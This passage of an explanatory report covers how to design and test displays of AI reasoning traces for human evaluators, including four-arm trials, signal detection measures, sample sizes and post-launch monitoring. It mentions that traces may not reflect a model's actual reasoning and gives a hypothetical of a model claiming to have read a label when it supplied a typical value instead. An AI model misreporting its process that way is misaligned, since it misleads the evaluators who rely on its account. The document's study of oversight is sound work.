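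A second AI model could adapt to more kinds of problem than a fixed rule, but it adds expense and delay and may miss the same kinds of error as the first model. When Park and colleagues gave AI models the same error-finding task as people, the models also detected omissions much less reliably than contradictions or invented details. If a second model can reliably identify the step most likely to be wrong, highlighting that step would help the evaluator more than just keeping it visible.

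Hidden steps should stay one click away, as in the nurse's short display. The display should also name them, for example "2 steps hidden: strength of the syrup, volume", because people are poor at noticing gaps. This takes little work to build, but clicking uses up some of the time saved. If a short display takes 20 seconds to check and the full one takes 60, an expert who opens the hidden steps half the time averages 40 seconds and loses half of the saving. An expert who rarely opens them keeps nearly all the saving but gets little protection. Employers also shouldn't treat the option to click as proof that the expert had a fair chance to see the error.

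Reviewing full traces at random can reveal errors that nobody suspected. The system would show the complete trace for a small share of answers to a second expert who has not seen the first expert's decision. The answers have to be chosen at random because experts would mostly pick ones they already doubted.

These reviews are better at measuring the problem than at catching errors. If an expert judges 100 answers a day, 10 percent of them are wrong and 5 percent go to review, reviewers see one wrong answer every two days on average. Collecting 50 wrong answers would take 100 working days with one expert, or five days with a team of 20. At 60 seconds each, the reviews take five minutes a day per expert reviewed. Reviewers will miss some errors too, since the expert in the example had only a 70 percent chance of catching the error even with the full trace.

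### What a full trace can leave out

None of these safeguards can reveal anything the model never wrote down. A trace may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so "full trace" means only that the display shows everything the model wrote.

Suppose one error in five leaves no sign in the trace, and the expert again has a 30 percent chance of detecting such an error from the answer. With the full trace, she now finds

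0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.62

of all errors, instead of 0.70. Shortening the trace makes no difference to the errors that were never in it, so it can neither gain nor lose as much as before. The break-even point for the other errors is still q = 0.25.

An evaluator needs information from outside the trace to catch an error that isn't written in it. For example, a model might claim to have read the strength from a bottle's label when it supplied a typical value instead. Every visible step can look correct, so the evaluator would have to check the bottle to find the error.

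## How to test a tailored display before relying on it

A designer can test a tailored display by randomly assigning evaluators to four groups, each with a different display. Everyone first takes the same short expertise test, even people whose display won't depend on the result. People who take the test get practice and learn that some answers are wrong, so giving it to only some groups could create a difference between them.

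### Four arms and three comparisons

Everyone in the first arm sees full reasoning, and everyone in the second sees short reasoning. In the third, the tailored arm, each person sees full or short reasoning according to a rule like the nurse's. The fourth arm is yoked to the tailored arm, as in Kalyuga and Sweller's algebra experiment, so its members see the same mix of full and short reasoning, assigned without regard to expertise.

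| Comparison | Question it answers | Accuracy in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning for all against short reasoning for all | Which single display is better? | 75% against 73% |
| Tailored display against the better single display | Is tailoring worth adopting? | 77% against 75% |
| Tailored display against yoked display | Does it help to match displays to expertise? | 77% against 74% |

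A tailored display can do well for reasons unrelated to expertise. Suppose a faulty rule shows full reasoning to nine people in ten, chosen effectively at random. The whole group would average 74.8 percent, 1.8 points higher than if everyone saw short reasoning. The yoked arm would also average 74.8 percent, which would show that the rule is useless. *Experimental Evaluation of Individualized Treatment Rules* (2019) uses the same kind of comparison for rules that choose a treatment for each person, and gives an example of a rule that does worse than randomly assigning the same mix of treatments.

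The tailored display also has to beat showing everyone the full reasoning. If the expertise test misclassifies one person in three, the tailored arm still beats the yoked arm by a point, but it only matches the results of showing everyone the full reasoning.

### What to record

The trial should separately count how often evaluators accept wrong answers (overreliance) and how often they reject right ones (underreliance). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions and 13 reported overreliance, but only eight reported underreliance.

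Most of those studies asked people to decide before they saw the AI's advice, which allows two further measures. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when their own was wrong and the AI's is right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when it was right and the AI's is wrong. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, researchers can't infer reliance when the first decision already matches the AI's.

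But asking evaluators for a first decision changes what the trial tests, because it makes any display resemble the fill-in display and can reduce overreliance by itself. If evaluators won't make a first decision in normal use, testers should ask for one only in a small separate group.

Evaluators who reject an answer should also mark the first faulty step. The form should include an option for "the error is in a hidden step", or people with the short display will score badly even when they have correctly worked out what went wrong. The time per answer should include time spent opening hidden steps, and the total time should include the expertise test.

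About a week later, everyone should judge or solve some new problems without help, to test whether they learned anything or lost skill through lack of practice. This is a separate outcome, and a good result on it can't make up for accepting wrong answers during the trial.

### Telling better discrimination from greater suspicion

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, can show whether evaluators have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones or only more suspicious. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using it to study how people detect inaccurate and unfair outputs.

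Call it a hit when an evaluator rejects a wrong answer, and a false alarm when an evaluator rejects a right one. Let z(x) be the point on a standard bell curve with a share x of the curve below it, so that z(0.5) = 0. Then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Discrimination, d′, is zero for someone who rejects right and wrong answers equally often, and rises as the two rates move apart. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence of a problem someone needs before rejecting an answer. A lower c means more suspicion. (Some papers define c with the opposite sign.)

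The table gives invented results for three displays, each tested on 100 wrong and 100 right answers.

| Display | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Accuracy in the test | Accuracy if the AI is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 20 | 1.37 | 0.16 | 75% | 79% |
| B | 80 | 30 | 1.37 | −0.16 | 75% | 71% |
| C | 80 | 20 | 1.68 | 0.00 | 80% | 80% |

For display A, z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.20) is −0.842, so d′ is 0.524 + 0.842, or about 1.37. People catch ten more errors with display B than with A, but d′ is the same, so B has only made them more suspicious. If a report gave only hits, B would look like an improvement. With display C, people catch the same ten extra errors without any more false alarms, which is the result to aim for when tailoring a display.

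More suspicion can still be worth having. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains that the best criterion depends on how common errors are, on d′ and on the costs of each outcome. If a share w of the AI's answers is wrong, and missing an error costs k times as much as a false alarm, the best value is

c = ln[(1 − w) ÷ (w × k)] ÷ d′

With w = 0.1 and k = 9, the best c is 0, and displays A and B are equally good. If a missed error is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the best c is about −0.6, and B is better than A. A designer could try to get the same effect with less effort, without testing expertise, by telling evaluators how often the AI is wrong and how harmful a missed error is. Just encouraging distrust may not work, though. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, fostering distrust of wrong AI advice did not improve people's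 performance at classifying images.

Research on a game that teaches players to recognize fake news shows that suspicion can easily be mistaken for skill. *Re-examining the bad news game* cites a re-analysis of earlier experiments that found players became more reluctant to call headlines true. In the paper's own preregistered test with Indian participants, the game did not significantly improve their ability to tell true headlines from fake ones.

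Two recent experiments with AI models as judges found large shifts in the criterion, in opposite directions. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 14 models judged answers to questions about images. When a plausible explanation came with the answer, the models' rejection rate for wrong answers fell by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points. Average accuracy fell by less than two points because the models also rejected fewer right answers, and d′ did not clearly change.

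In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements. More detailed traces made some of the models more likely to flag a recommendation as wrong. The most susceptible model's false alarms rose from 58 to 96 percent, while hits across all five stayed above 99 percent. The models were always shown the review that revealed each mistake, which may be why they missed so few. Neither experiment shows which way people's criterion would move, but a trial that reported only hits would miss the shift found here, and one that reported only accuracy could miss the shift in the first experiment.

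When each person makes only a few judgments, some will have a hit rate of exactly 1 or a false-alarm rate of exactly 0, and z is then infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction:

corrected rate = (count + 0.5) ÷ (number of items + 1)

Someone who catches all ten errors gets a corrected hit rate of 10.5 ÷ 11, or 0.95. Researchers should also avoid calculating a single d′ from everyone's pooled answers, because mixing suspicious and trusting people makes discrimination look worse than it is.

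### How many evaluators the trial needs

In the invented example, tailoring raises accuracy from 75 to 77 percent. Suppose the researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting this rise (80 percent power) with the usual 5 percent significance level. If all judgments are independent, each arm needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.77 × 0.23) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 7,150 judgments

But judgments by the same person tend to resemble each other, so 20 judgments from one evaluator carry less information than one judgment from each of 20 evaluators. If each person makes k judgments with a correlation of r between them, the trial needs 1 + (k − 1) × r times as many judgments as it would if they were independent. With k = 20 and r = 0.05, it needs 1.95 times as many. Each arm then needs about 13,900 judgments from roughly 700 evaluators, and the four arms need 2,800 evaluators. The studies that Raees and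 Papangelis reviewed had about 309 participants on average, less than half the number needed for one arm.

A less accurate expertise test means the trial needs more evaluators. If the test misclassifies one person in ten, the gain shrinks to 1.4 points, and each arm needs about 1,440 evaluators. Asking each person for more judgments reduces the number of evaluators needed, but the original trial still needs about 530 per arm with 40 judgments each, and at least 360 however many judgments each person makes.

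The comparison between the tailored and yoked arms is easier to pass, since the expected gap is three points and about 310 evaluators per arm are enough. An employer can't decide whether to adopt the display from that comparison alone, though researchers with a limited budget may be tempted to run only that one.

A human study in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem with small samples. Nineteen undergraduates judged answers to competition mathematics problems. They were right 83.6 percent of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9 percent when they also saw the model's justification. Reliably testing for a difference that small would take about 3,100 independent judgments with each display, and the study had about 150.

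Even 700 evaluators per arm may be too few to rule out extra overreliance. If half the answers are wrong and people accept 30 percent of those, the trial has 80 percent power only to detect a rise in that acceptance rate of about 2.6 percentage points or more. The smallest detectable rise is probably larger, because a trusting person accepts wrong answers of every kind, which makes that person's judgments more correlated.

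### A cheaper first trial

A designer can test every evaluator's expertise, keep only those who would get the short display under the tailoring rule, and randomly assign them to full or short reasoning. This is more efficient than comparing a tailored group with a group that all sees full reasoning, because novices would see full reasoning in both groups, adding noise without contributing to the difference.

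In the invented example, experts gain four points from short reasoning. With 20 judgments each and the same correlation, the researchers could detect this gain with about 280 experts in total. Experts are half of the pool, so the researchers would need to test about 560 people to find that many, compared with 1,400 people for two arms of the larger trial.

*Neyman Meets Causal Machine Learning* (Li and Imai, 2024) generalizes this idea. Researchers can randomly assign everyone, including novices, to one of two treatments, then estimate how well a tailoring rule would have done from the people assigned the treatment it would have chosen. Under some simplifying assumptions, this measures the rule's advantage over a random mix of treatments more precisely than an experiment that assigns people to the rule itself. It also lets researchers compare many rules on the same data.

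These designs keep each person's display fixed, so they can't show what happens when a display changes as someone works. The nurse's rule changes the display, and people might make mistakes while getting used to a new layout. The four-arm trial is therefore worth its cost only if the cheaper trial first finds that experts do better when they see less reasoning.

### How such a trial can mislead

Evaluators can rate a display highly even when it doesn't improve their judgment. Raees and Papangelis warn that ratings of trust and confidence don't necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Before collecting data, researchers should name accuracy as the main outcome and set the largest increase in overreliance they would accept. Otherwise, if the trial finds no gain in accuracy, they might instead report that people liked the new display.

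The proportion of wrong answers also affects the result. Making half of the answers wrong gives more information about missed errors, but it can make people more suspicious than they would be at work. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* cites an experiment in which the game raised ratings of true items when true and false items were equally common, but not when most were false. One solution is to run the main trial with half of the answers wrong, then check the result in a smaller group that sees wrong answers at the AI's real error rate.

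Seeded errors may be easier to spot than a strong model's mistakes. Zhu and colleagues used AI judges to measure how well seven models' justifications helped separate right answers from wrong ones. The most accurate models tended to score among the lowest, and the gap was mostly on wrong answers. A person who changes one number in an otherwise sound trace may not produce an error as convincing as a strong model's real mistake. But real mistakes take a lot of work to collect. If the model is wrong on 2 percent of answers, finding 200 mistakes means checking about 10,000 answers.

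Sometimes no available evaluator is expert enough to check the answers reliably. If the researchers' answer key is wrong on a random 5 percent of items, a true gain of 2 points will appear as 1.8. The distortion is greater if the key contains the same mistakes as the AI's answers. Evaluators who correctly reject those answers are then marked wrong, and the display that makes people most likely to agree with the AI may score highest. The trial should use problems that someone can settle another way, such as by running a program or waiting to see whether a forecast comes true. Researchers can also give evaluators problems just beyond their knowledge that a specialist can still check. Neither method guarantees the same result on problems that even the specialist can't solve.

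Choosing the display rule's thresholds using the trial's own data exaggerates the gain. Suppose the researchers try ten equally good thresholds in an arm of 700 evaluators. If the ten estimates were independent, chance would make the best-looking threshold appear about 0.8 points better than it is. In practice the exaggeration would be somewhat smaller, because the estimates share the same people.

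The simplest protection is to set the thresholds on one group of people and test them on another. Li and Imai describe cross-fitting, which wastes less data. Researchers divide the data into, say, five parts, set the thresholds on four and test them on the fifth, then repeat until each part has served as the test. The average result measures how well the method of setting thresholds works, rather than any one set of thresholds.

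### Watching for failure after launch

A successful trial shows that tailoring worked for one group of people and one AI model, and both can change. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, even the most useful display stopped helping as people became more practised.

The clearest sign of failure is that experts catch fewer seeded errors with the short display than with the full one. To measure this, the system has to keep showing experts the full display for a random share of the answers they evaluate. That share must include ordinary answers as well as seeded ones, or the full display will reveal which answers contain seeded errors.

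Other signs can appear sooner. Experts may almost never open hidden steps, or spend no longer on wrong answers than on right ones. Reviewers who check randomly chosen full traces may keep finding errors in steps the display hid. If the rule classifies more and more people as experts while reviewers find as many errors that evaluators missed as before, evaluators may have learned to recognize the seeded errors.

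People's trust in the AI is a poor warning signal because it can reflect how the AI used to perform. Participants in *Interacting with fallible AI* noticed when the advice got worse, and their trust fell. When the advice improved, their trust did not return to its original level. A drop in acceptance this month may therefore be a reaction to an AI model that the employer has already replaced.

A rule for returning to full reasoning should be in writing before launch. Suppose 20 experts each judge 100 answers a day, one answer in 20 contains a seeded error, and the system shows a random tenth of all answers in full. After 20 working days, the team will have judged about 200 seeded errors with the full display and 1,800 with the short one. The rule could then be:

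- If the team catches at least 5 percentage points fewer errors with the short display, everyone returns to full reasoning.
- If the AI model changes, or a missed error in a hidden step causes serious harm, everyone returns to full reasoning at once.

If experts actually catch 80 percent of errors with either display, chance will trigger the first condition in about 5 percent of checks. If they catch 80 percent with full reasoning and 70 percent with the short version, a check will detect the problem about 95 percent of the time. A check would miss a true gap of 5 points about half the time, so a dangerous task needs a lower threshold or more seeded errors.

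The employer needs less evidence to return to full reasoning than to move away from it, provided full reasoning was the better single display in the trial. If short reasoning was better for everyone, the employer should fall back to that instead. Either way, the employer should resume tailoring only after repeating the cheaper trial with the current AI model and evaluators.
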